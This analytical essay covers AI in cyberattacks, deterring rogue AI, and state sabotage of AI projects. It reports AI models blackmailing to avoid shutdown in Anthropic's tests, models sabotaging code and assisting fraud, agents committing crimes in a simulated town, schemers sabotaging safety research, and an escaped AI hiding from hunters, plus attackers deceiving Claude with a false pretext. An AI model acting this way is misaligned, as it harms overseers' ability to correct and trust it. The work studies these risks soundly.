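In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known AI-run espionage campaign, the Chinese state-sponsored one that Maschmeyer examined. It came to light because the operators used someone else's model, Anthropic's Claude. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and people made only about four to six important decisions in each attack.

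Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the group's accounts over the next ten days and warned the targets. It could do this because every instruction passed through its computers. When attackers run a downloadable model on their own machines, no AI company can notice or cut them off. As downloadable models improve, defenders will lose one of the protections that worked best in this case.

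That change already seems to be under way. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available attack programs combined with either cheap downloadable models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October, received the most attention.

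These attacks were less sophisticated than the Zero Energy results might suggest. The NCSC said they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future programs might be quieter. The main difference was that AI could search continuously and cheaply, so a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

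A few weeks earlier, on 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because if criminals who used to work by hand have switched to ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total number of attacks does not. Criminals may also never have been interested in many of the newly patched flaws, since they can still get in with stolen passwords.

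### Near-term danger and later advantage

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. They argue in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI can shorten an attacker's work more easily than a defender's. Finding a flaw, building an exploit and writing a deceptive email are fairly self-contained tasks. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and repair systems while people are using them, and they have to keep doing this indefinitely.

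In the dental insurer example, an AI agent could reduce the thief's weeks of trial and error to an afternoon. The image program's maker could also write the patch in an afternoon, but testing it and getting thousands of customers to install it would take much longer, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how capable the AI is.

The report also repeats the saying that defenders must protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once". This describes the initial break-in well but is less accurate afterwards. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, got in but were then caught. A defender who expects some break-ins can win by making each later step risky for the attacker, which is why it matters so much that AISI's test had no defenders.

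The National Academies think the advantage could eventually shift to defenders. Most organisations now check their security from time to time, for example with a yearly test. AI could continuously inspect systems, find and patch flaws, watch for intruders and respond to them, using one up-to-date picture of the whole network. It could also help prove mathematically that important software behaves as intended, as seL4's developers proved for their small kernel. Defenders can give AI more information to work with than attackers can, because they see far more of their own systems than an outsider does.

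This is a plausible reason for a lasting advantage, and it fits Maschmeyer's argument that AI suits detection better than deception. The advantage depends on owners giving AI access to their systems and acting on what it finds. The report says this will need new incentives, and that limiting access to the best models and chips can only help temporarily. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, an introduction to joint work with the NCSC, is more optimistic about the current balance. It describes helping organisations "retain a defender advantage" through stronger systems, better detection and automatic responses, which assumes that they already have one.

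The National Academies' judgement that AI will help attackers more in the near term seems right for poorly maintained systems, where the NCSC already sees low-effort attacks succeed. It is less certain for organisations that patch quickly and have competent people or software responding to alarms, even at weekends. The case for a later advantage to defenders is mostly a forecast, since nobody has yet shown continuous AI defence working for years across a large, untidy organisation.

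Even if the forecast is right, it may not help people hunt a rogue AI. Whoever controls a system, lawfully or not, has the advantage of seeing all of it. A capable AI could watch every program and connection on a machine it had captured, while the people hunting it would start out knowing very little about that machine. Continuous defence would help people keep a rogue AI out of their systems, but the AI could use similar techniques to protect the machines it had captured.

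### The data that would settle it

According to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Several kinds of data would help.

Researchers could first run a network like Zero Energy with the same model attacking and defending, and vary each side's budget. Suppose an attacker with a $168 budget always wins against an undefended network. Defenders would have a large advantage in that test if $20 of AI monitoring during the attack cut its success rate to one in ten, but attackers would have the advantage if the same reduction took $2,000. The defender's costs should also include false alarms, any working systems it broke, and monitoring in weeks without an attack. AISI's current results give only the attacker's half of this comparison.

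Investigators could find out whether defenders are patching flaws before attackers exploit them by recording, for each serious flaw, when the fix came out, when the first attack took place, and how many machines were still exposed on the day of that attack. The number of patches released, which officials often cite, cannot show this, because a large number could mean that software is becoming safer or that attackers have more clues about how to attack machines whose owners are slow to update.

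Searching the same software repeatedly with better models would also help. If each new model found fewer serious flaws in code that had barely changed, the flaws would be running out, and defenders would have good reason to expect a lasting advantage. If each model found as many as the last, attackers would keep getting new ways in. Because AI now writes so much new code, researchers would have to count flaws in old and new code separately.

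Finally, governments need to know how many attacks succeed, how much harm they do and whom they hurt. A count of AI-assisted attacks shows what tools criminals use, but not whether victims are worse off than before. The best evidence would come from following the same organisations for several years, with small firms counted separately from banks and ministries. Large organisations could become safer while small firms were robbed more often, and an average would hide both changes. Researchers would also need records of failed attacks, which targets have little reason to report and often never notice.

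## Whether the threat of attack can deter an AI system

If breaking into computers is easy, people could threaten to attack the machines a rogue AI runs on. An AI that expected to lose its machines after misbehaving might behave, and then nobody would have to release a system to hunt it down.

Deterrence doesn't require an AI system to feel fear. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious and considers only whether their behaviour follows incentives. By that standard, an AI system cares about losing a server if the prospect of losing it changes what the system does.

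### What the AI would have to know, want and expect

A threat can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it. The AI might read about the threat in its training data or instructions, or come across it while working. By default, a model carries no memory from one conversation to the next, so it may forget the threat, and other copies won't learn from one copy's punishment unless they hear of it. Developers could train the model on documents describing the threat, a method that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests for teaching an AI about a deal. But publicizing a threat also helps the AI prepare for it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that models already train on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to giving an adversary "our war plans".

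The AI also has to care about the harm an attack would do to it. Almost any goal seems to give it a reason to avoid being destroyed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose task is to fetch coffee, and observes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But a second copy can fetch the coffee, so an AI with many copies may have little reason to avoid losing some of them.

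Destruction might even serve some AIs' goals. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down. Its developers would keep it in a fairly weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out of the weak enclosure and immediately switch itself off. The idea is speculative, and Conitzer lists many ways it could go wrong. If such an AI couldn't reach its switch, a threat to destroy it for misbehaving would give it a reason to misbehave.

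The AI might also reasonably doubt the threat, since nobody has yet shown that a hunter works. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) adds that both sides would have a reason to bluff about their strength, and neither could check the other's claims against an earlier conflict.

Assurance, the promise to spare an AI that complies, may be the hardest condition to meet. Companies routinely replace old software, even if it has behaved well. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner would prefer a replacement with 80% overlap and can legally delete the first AI. If that AI expects its owner to switch it off anyway, they argue, threatening it with penalties adds "no marginal disincentive".

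### How a threat can backfire

A simple model shows how much assurance matters. Let *p* be the chance that people catch the AI if it misbehaves, *G* what it gains if they don't, and *C* what it loses if they do. Let *V* be what it gets by complying. The AI compares two amounts:

- Misbehaving: (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*
- Complying: *V*

Suppose *G* is 10, *C* is 10, *V* is 4 and *p* is 0.5. Misbehaving is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and complying is worth 4, so the AI complies. If people stopped the AI half the time but did not also punish it, *C* would be 0, misbehaving would be worth 5, and the AI would misbehave.

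Better detection could achieve the same result without punishment, so nobody would need to build a weapon. Under this approach, called deterrence by denial, misbehaving is worth less than 4 once people stop more than 60% of attempts, even with *C* at zero.

Now suppose the AI thinks there is a chance *q* that people will attack it even if it complies. Complying is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qC*. If *q* is 0.4, that comes to:

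0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6

Misbehaving is still worth 0, while complying is now worth −1.6, so the AI does better to misbehave. The threat has backfired because it lowered the value of complying by 5.6 (from 4) and the value of misbehaving by only 5 (from 5). With these numbers, the AI complies only if it thinks the chance of an undeserved attack is below about 29%.

A harsher punishment doesn't always help. The advantage of complying over misbehaving is:

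(1 − *q*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*G* + (*p* − *q*)*C*

The punishment appears only in the last term, multiplied by *p* − *q*. A harsher punishment therefore helps only if the AI thinks people are more likely to attack it for misbehaving than for complying. The table keeps *p* at 0.5 and varies *q* and the punishment.

| Chance of attack despite complying (*q*) | Cost of attack (*C*) | Value of misbehaving | Value of complying | Better choice |
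|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Comply |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | −1.6 | Misbehave |
| 0.4 | 30 | −10 | −9.6 | Comply, narrowly |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | −4.4 | Misbehave |
| 0.6 | 30 | −10 | −16.4 | Misbehave |

The last two rows are quite realistic. A compliant AI stays in a data centre where its owner can delete it at any time, while an escaped AI is hard to find. An AI might therefore conclude that obedience is the riskier choice. Salib and Goldstein's argument is the extreme case, in which *q* is 1 and misbehaving is better unless the AI is certain that people will catch it.

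Harsh penalties may also make auditors less vigilant. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026) model one AI that does a task and another that uses resources to audit it. They argue that stronger penalties can deter the first AI but also weaken the incentive to audit, presumably because the auditor finds less. In the earlier model, with *q* at zero, doubling *C* from 10 to 20 lowers the detection rate needed for compliance from 30% to 20%. If the auditor relaxes so much that the detection rate falls below 20%, the harsher penalty deters less than the milder one did.

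In the model, the AI makes one decision by comparing averages, and nobody knows how to measure *G*, *C* or *V* for a real system. The model is useful mainly for showing which beliefs a threat has to change.

### Why a powerful rogue AI may be beyond deterrence

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful rogue AI. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to weigh consequences and avoid punishment as a human adversary would. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect.

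The first part of this argument is weak. An AI that tries to preserve itself cares about at least one kind of harm, and a highly capable one should be good at weighing it. The second part is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI's psychology. An AI with copies in many places has little to lose from any one attack, and it can make itself hard to find. Suppose *p* falls to 0.05 and *C* to 1. Misbehaving is then worth 9.45 and complying at most 4, so an AI that fully understands the threat would still ignore it.

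Deterrence is more likely to work on a weaker AI with its own goals. Salib and Goldstein focus on systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by fighting. Redwood Research considers still weaker systems that are *scheming*, meaning they pursue their own aims while pretending to cooperate. In its story, one such system, CoCo-Q, wants power and finds several vulnerabilities in its data centre. None is likely enough to succeed to justify the risk of discovery, so CoCo-Q never tries to take over.

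Redwood calls an AI "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. Suppose an AI values that control at 1,000, would lose 10 if it tried and failed, and would get 4 by complying. At a 1% chance of success, trying is worth 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, so the AI complies. At 2%, trying is worth 10.2, so it tries. At 10%, people would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 106 to deter it. They can't take more than everything the AI has, so an AI with very large ambitions may stop being deterrable after a small improvement in ability.

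CoCo-Q is also deterred by ordinary monitoring inside the company. Its owners know where it runs and can switch it off, so they don't need to hunt it down. Attack capability therefore adds least for the AIs that are easiest to deter. The threat of being hunted down might still discourage an AI from escaping, if it expected to be safer staying.

Even then, the threat would mostly deter misbehaviour that people can detect. In Redwood's story, CoCo-Q quietly sabotages safety research, because bad work in that field is hard to recognise.

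### Blackmail in fictional companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is among the best-known tests of how AI models respond to a threat to their existence. Models worked as agents in fictional companies, and in some scenarios a model faced replacement or shutdown and could blackmail someone to prevent it. Models from several developers did so. Anthropic had deliberately left them no other way to achieve their goals, and found that they preferred ethical methods when they had the option. Anthropic knew of no case of a model doing this in real use.

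Those results no longer hold, at least for Anthropic's models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training experiments that reduced the behaviour. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%.

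A much smaller set of examples worked just as well. In these, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, so the model never practised the situation in the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to hold and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of this training threatened the model with an attack. In the deterrence model's terms, it reduced *G*, what the AI stood to gain from misbehaving.

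According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The earliest of those scores are somewhat suspect, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems, with leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

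The blackmail tests provide little evidence about deterrence, partly because they contained the wrong kind of threat. A deterrent threat has the form "we will shut you down if you do this". In the blackmail scenarios, people planned to shut the model down even though it had done nothing wrong, and blackmail gave it a chance to stop them. Here *q* is close to 1, and the deterrence model predicts misbehaviour. The results fit that prediction, but they don't show what the models would have done if good behaviour could have prevented the shutdown.

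The fictional setting is another problem. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters usually do in fiction. Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, reports that Gemini raised this possibility in its written reasoning in 12 of 20 runs. It isn't clear how this suspicion affects behaviour. A model might behave well to pass the test, or badly because it believes nobody can get hurt. A rogue AI that had spent weeks protecting real servers would have much better evidence that a threat to them was real.

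A more useful experiment would give the same AI system the same task many times, changing only the chance of detection, the penalty and the chance of being penalised despite behaving well. If the system were weighing these risks, its behaviour should change roughly as the deterrence model predicts.

### Punishing agents in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) carried out part of that experiment. They built a simulated town for ten agents running on xAI's model Grok. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. Most crimes earned the offender Influence, a score that raised that agent's pay.

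The most informative study compared two towns where a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one town, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime, between 6.5% and 48.6% depending on the crime. In the other, a signed record of every action proved any true report.

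Nine of the agents committed 11 crimes across five runs in the town where proof was certain, compared with 28 in the other town. The tenth agent, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and punishment seemed to have no effect on it. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the two towns and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Half of the repeat offences came within about an hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict instead of as a drawback.

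However, agents in this town could still expect to gain more Influence from crime than they lost. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points. A larger penalty might have deterred an agent that weighed gains against losses, but Anchor probably didn't do so. In an earlier study, switching off the effects of Influence had made no clear difference to crime, which suggests that Anchor was following its instructions regardless of how much Influence it gained.

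The nine agents' better behaviour is also hard to explain. Where proof was certain, their instructions included the words "a reported crime is always proven", and those words alone may have improved their behaviour. This makes the effect of the record harder to study, but it matters less for research on threats, because threats work by being believed.

A final study tested the effect of punishing innocent agents. One organisation ran the town dishonestly and got 55 penalties imposed on innocent agents from two other organisations. The deterrence model suggests that those agents should have behaved worse, since good behaviour no longer protected them. They tried to attack the dishonest organisation's agents 5 times, compared with 6 times when that organisation was honest. But their instructions said the town would refuse any attempted crime, so they had little to gain by trying.

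Prevention worked much better than punishment. When the town blocked crimes before they took effect, none succeeded in eight runs across the first two studies, however often Anchor tried. Blocking also protected the agents who reported crimes, whom offenders attacked 32 times in the two towns. These results come from one model, with at most five runs for each set of rules, and the researchers helped design the system that did the blocking. They are still the most direct evidence so far, and suggest that an AI whose instructions or training strongly favour conflict may not respond to penalties at all.

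An AI that does respond to the threat may keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to detect. *Deviant Machines* describes "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders react to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. The nearest example in AI comes from training, where developers penalise unwanted behaviour. Anthropic found that exposing the reasoning of one line of models to grading pressure "substantially damaged" its usefulness for monitoring. A hunter might have a similar effect on an AI that has already escaped. For example, if the hunter finds copies by their heavy use of processors, the AI can run more slowly to stay hidden for longer.

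### What people could offer instead

People can also make good behaviour more attractive by offering the AI a reward for it, which raises *V* in the deterrence model. When *q* was 0.4, the AI misbehaved because complying was worth −1.6. If people double *V* from 4 to 8, complying is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8, and the AI complies. But it has to believe the offer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will provide the extra 4, complying is worth −0.4, and it misbehaves again.

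Goldstein, the philosopher who also co-wrote the paper on AI rights, explains why an offer should usually be possible, using a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain wars. Two sides are competing over resources worth 1, and fighting would destroy 20% of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

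Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and people think they have a 60% chance, the AI will want at least 0.56 and people at least 0.48, which adds up to more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.

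Bargaining can also fail if one side is growing stronger. An AI that accepts a small share this year may demand a much larger one next year, after an upgrade. People who expect this have a reason to attack now, which gives the AI a reason to attack first. Some agreements would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that lets people install an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so Goldstein expects compromise on off switches to be unusually difficult.

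Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to the law. Their starting point is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They use these illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

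If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It therefore attacks in either case, and the same reasoning applies to people.

A legal right not to be deleted might not solve this. In the paper's example, such a right moves 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys, leaving people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer using its labour to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 to the attacker instead of 5,000, no transfer can satisfy both sides. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Respecting the right would also only make people worse off, so an AI would have good reason to doubt that they would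 do so for long.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. People might then provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all future trades. In the table, attacking a peaceful opponent gains an extra 2,000. If trade were worth 300 a year to each side, seven years of it would be worth more, at 2,100, ignoring that later gains usually count for less.

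In their proposal, courts would enforce small contracts, and the value of continued trade would keep both sides at peace. They don't suggest that a court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue. The proposal assumes that the AI still needs something from people, which they admit may not be true of the most powerful systems. Compensating an AI with computing power might also make it stronger, which could cause the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about.

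Redwood Research makes a more modest proposal for early schemers. A company would offer a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers', a payment for revealing itself and helping to make later AIs safe. The AI might stop sabotaging research, disclose the vulnerabilities it knew about, and explain any secret signals it used to cooperate with other copies. A foundation would hold the money and spend it on harmless things the AI valued. Since these AIs have little chance of taking over and expect more capable successors to replace them, even a fairly small payment might beat their alternatives.

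Trust would be a serious problem for both sides. An AI that admits to scheming gives its developer a reason to retrain or delete it, and it may not remember the promise that persuaded it to confess. Developers also routinely lie to AIs, in safety tests and in ordinary prompts, so an AI may suspect that the offer is another test. Redwood suggests that developers mark certain messages in a way no one else can, and never lie in them. It also suggests starting with small deals that developers honor immediately, so that later models can learn from their training data that people kept their word.

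The developer may not know whether the AI has done what it promised. An AI could reveal two vulnerabilities and keep quiet about a third. A harmless AI could also claim to be a schemer to collect the payment. Redwood would hold back most of the money until people have better tools for examining an AI's motives, perhaps years later, and would pay only AIs that really had been scheming. Waiting gives the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, but a distant payment is worth little to an AI that cares mainly about the near future. Paying only schemers also rewards the AIs that went wrong.

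The law doesn't yet offer much help. AIs can't sue, so Redwood's foundation would have human trustees to represent them, though Redwood concedes that binding the trustees to that task might be difficult. Conitzer suggests a reward that doesn't require a bank account. Developers could promise an AI that wants to shut down that they will switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. The AI would still have to trust them not to turn it back on.

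A company also can't promise what governments will do. A state that believed a rival's AI was about to give the rival a decisive advantage might attack the data centre even if the AI had behaved well. So the AI's estimate of *q* would depend partly on relations between states, which neither the AI nor its developer controls.

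## Whether threats of sabotage between states deter or escalate

States can also threaten one another, to deter the people who build a dangerous AI rather than the AI itself. This avoids several of the problems with threatening software. A government reads and remembers its rivals' warnings, and unlike an AI, it can't escape a threat by copying itself onto other machines. It also has cities, an economy and its own survival to lose. But the threat has to work before the AI escapes, because afterwards its builders can't bring it back under control.

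*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan of this kind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

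### From spying to strikes

If the United States were about to build a superintelligence, China would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. If Americans kept control of the superintelligence, they might soon have weapons that China could not match, and might even be able to neutralise China's nuclear arsenal, while losing control would endanger everyone, including China. The United States would have the same reasons to disable a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should expect to finish building a superintelligence.

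In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the danger to come mainly from an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps that a worried state could climb:

- **Spying.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
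- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly interfere with training, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
- **Open cyberattack.** Hackers visibly disrupt a data centre, for example through its cooling or power supply.
- **Physical strikes.** The state destroys data centres with missiles or other weapons.
- **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

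A state that starts near the bottom of the escalation ladder gives its rival a chance to back down. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, and to accept inspections. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly observation planes over one another's territory. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so well that sabotage becomes impossible. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the superpowers' missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

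Keeping AI projects vulnerable is risky, because a flaw that lets Chinese hackers into an American data centre also lets in criminals, and might let a misbehaving model escape. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists forgoing the highest level of security among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Inspections would be a much safer way to reassure a rival than weak security, since a government can choose whom to admit.

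*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it, and that governments could increase both. More ability to sabotage would mean more attack tools, which critics warn could be stolen or escape.

### Seeing what a rival is building

A state can't sabotage a bid for dominance that it hasn't noticed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that developers might spread training across many sites or move it underground. Satellite images of a data centre can't show how dangerous the model inside it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress.

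*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that AI developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software flaws. A model can also become much more capable after its main training, when people give it tools or train it further. Foreign spies have to estimate all this with less access than the developers have.

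Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a determined state to get inside. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM.

The point about size and heat is good for as long as AI needs such large sites. The claim that MAIM adds no danger of its own is less convincing, because a state that has promised to attack apparent bids for dominance will pay more for each mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid. Suppose also that spies would recognise 90% of real bids, and would mistake ordinary development for a bid 10% of the time:

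- Real bid and an alarm: 5% × 90% = 4.5%
- No bid but an alarm: 95% × 10% = 9.5%
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.5) ≈ 32%

If a state attacked at every alarm, about two in three of its attacks would be responses to false alarms. Nobody knows the true figures, but intrusion detection has the same problem, because real attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. The plan isn't entirely circular, since spying provides some information before inspections begin. But while governments relied on spying alone, they would be making their first and most dangerous threats with the least information.

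### How much a rival will tolerate

A deterrent threat usually comes with a red line, a specific act that will trigger the response. With nuclear weapons, it is obvious when someone has crossed the line. But AI progress is gradual, and Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps so small that none seems to justify a war.

MIRI thinks MAIM's biggest problem is the lack of clear red lines that a rival can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the point where a huge number of AIs are designing their successors without human help, but MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. MIRI also expects AI to speed up researchers' work smoothly, so a laboratory would not switch from assisted to automated research on any particular day.

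Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know precisely what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but would probably send more aircraft if it knew that none would be shot down.

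Vagueness is tolerable in these cases partly because the country being warned can stay well away from the line, since it wouldn't turn off a city's power by accident in the course of ordinary business. AI companies, by contrast, approach the proposed line in their everyday work of using their models to build better ones. A vague warning might restrain them, or it might lead each side to believe it was still well within the limit.

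MIRI would draw the line for sabotage much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in one place. Foreign governments can observe factories and data centres far more easily than research methods. But such a line would also hold back a good deal of harmless and useful AI, so governments would accept it only if they wanted a halt very badly.

### Whether delay is enough

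Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and watch its performance closely, so they can go back to an earlier copy if someone tampers with it. Attacks on hardware have similar limits. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Mazarr, a RAND strategist, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably prevent it.

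In two exercises that MIRI describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both countries kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped development, though he concedes that the sample is small.

If sabotage can't be relied on to stop a project, it may not deter one either. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, argued in an earlier commentary that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. It may as well try. The comparison of gains and losses used for an AI system works here too. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and gets 10 by holding back, and let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops its project. The government should hold back once racing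 is worth no more than 10:

- If it loses only the project, at a cost of 5: 100(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 when *p* ≈ 0.86
- If it also suffers wider attacks, at a cost of 100: 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 when *p* = 0.45

With these invented numbers, sabotage alone has to succeed at least 86% of the time to deter. Adding a threat of wider attacks lowers the required rate to 45%. MIRI also worries that MAIM starts as deterrence by denial but would probably need the more dangerous deterrence by punishment to work against a state that wants superintelligence very much.

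Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is worthwhile. They expect MAIM to last for some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others keep them, but not for as long as nuclear deterrence has. Even a government determined to race would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest version of MAIM. But a delay helps only if people use the time well, and a state that has just lost a data centre to sabotage may be unwilling to negotiate.

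### How an attack could start a war

Wildeford and Delaney think a threat of sabotage may be hard to believe, because carrying it out could be disastrous for the state that made it. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. But MAIM also requires China's threat to attack American data centres to be believable. The better the policy deters attacks on American infrastructure, the less believable that threat becomes, especially against a data centre that supplies ordinary businesses or the armed forces.

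Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments now regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to see large training runs as close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and expect attitudes to change, as they did for nuclear weapons. MAD, they note, would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They consider a bid for total dominance to be aggression and sabotage to be self-defence. The government whose project was sabotaged would be unlikely to agree, particularly if it believed it was only training a better coding assistant.

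They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less reassuring since September 2025, because the United States and Israel have gone to war with Iran. One case isn't enough to show that sabotage leads to war. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The danger would grow if AI projects became hard to hack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM would then rest on missile threats alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Better computer security is desirable for almost every other reason, but it would remove the mildest forms of sabotage and leave the most severe.

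Delaney has estimated how likely the whole dynamic is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then another 60% that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

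0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

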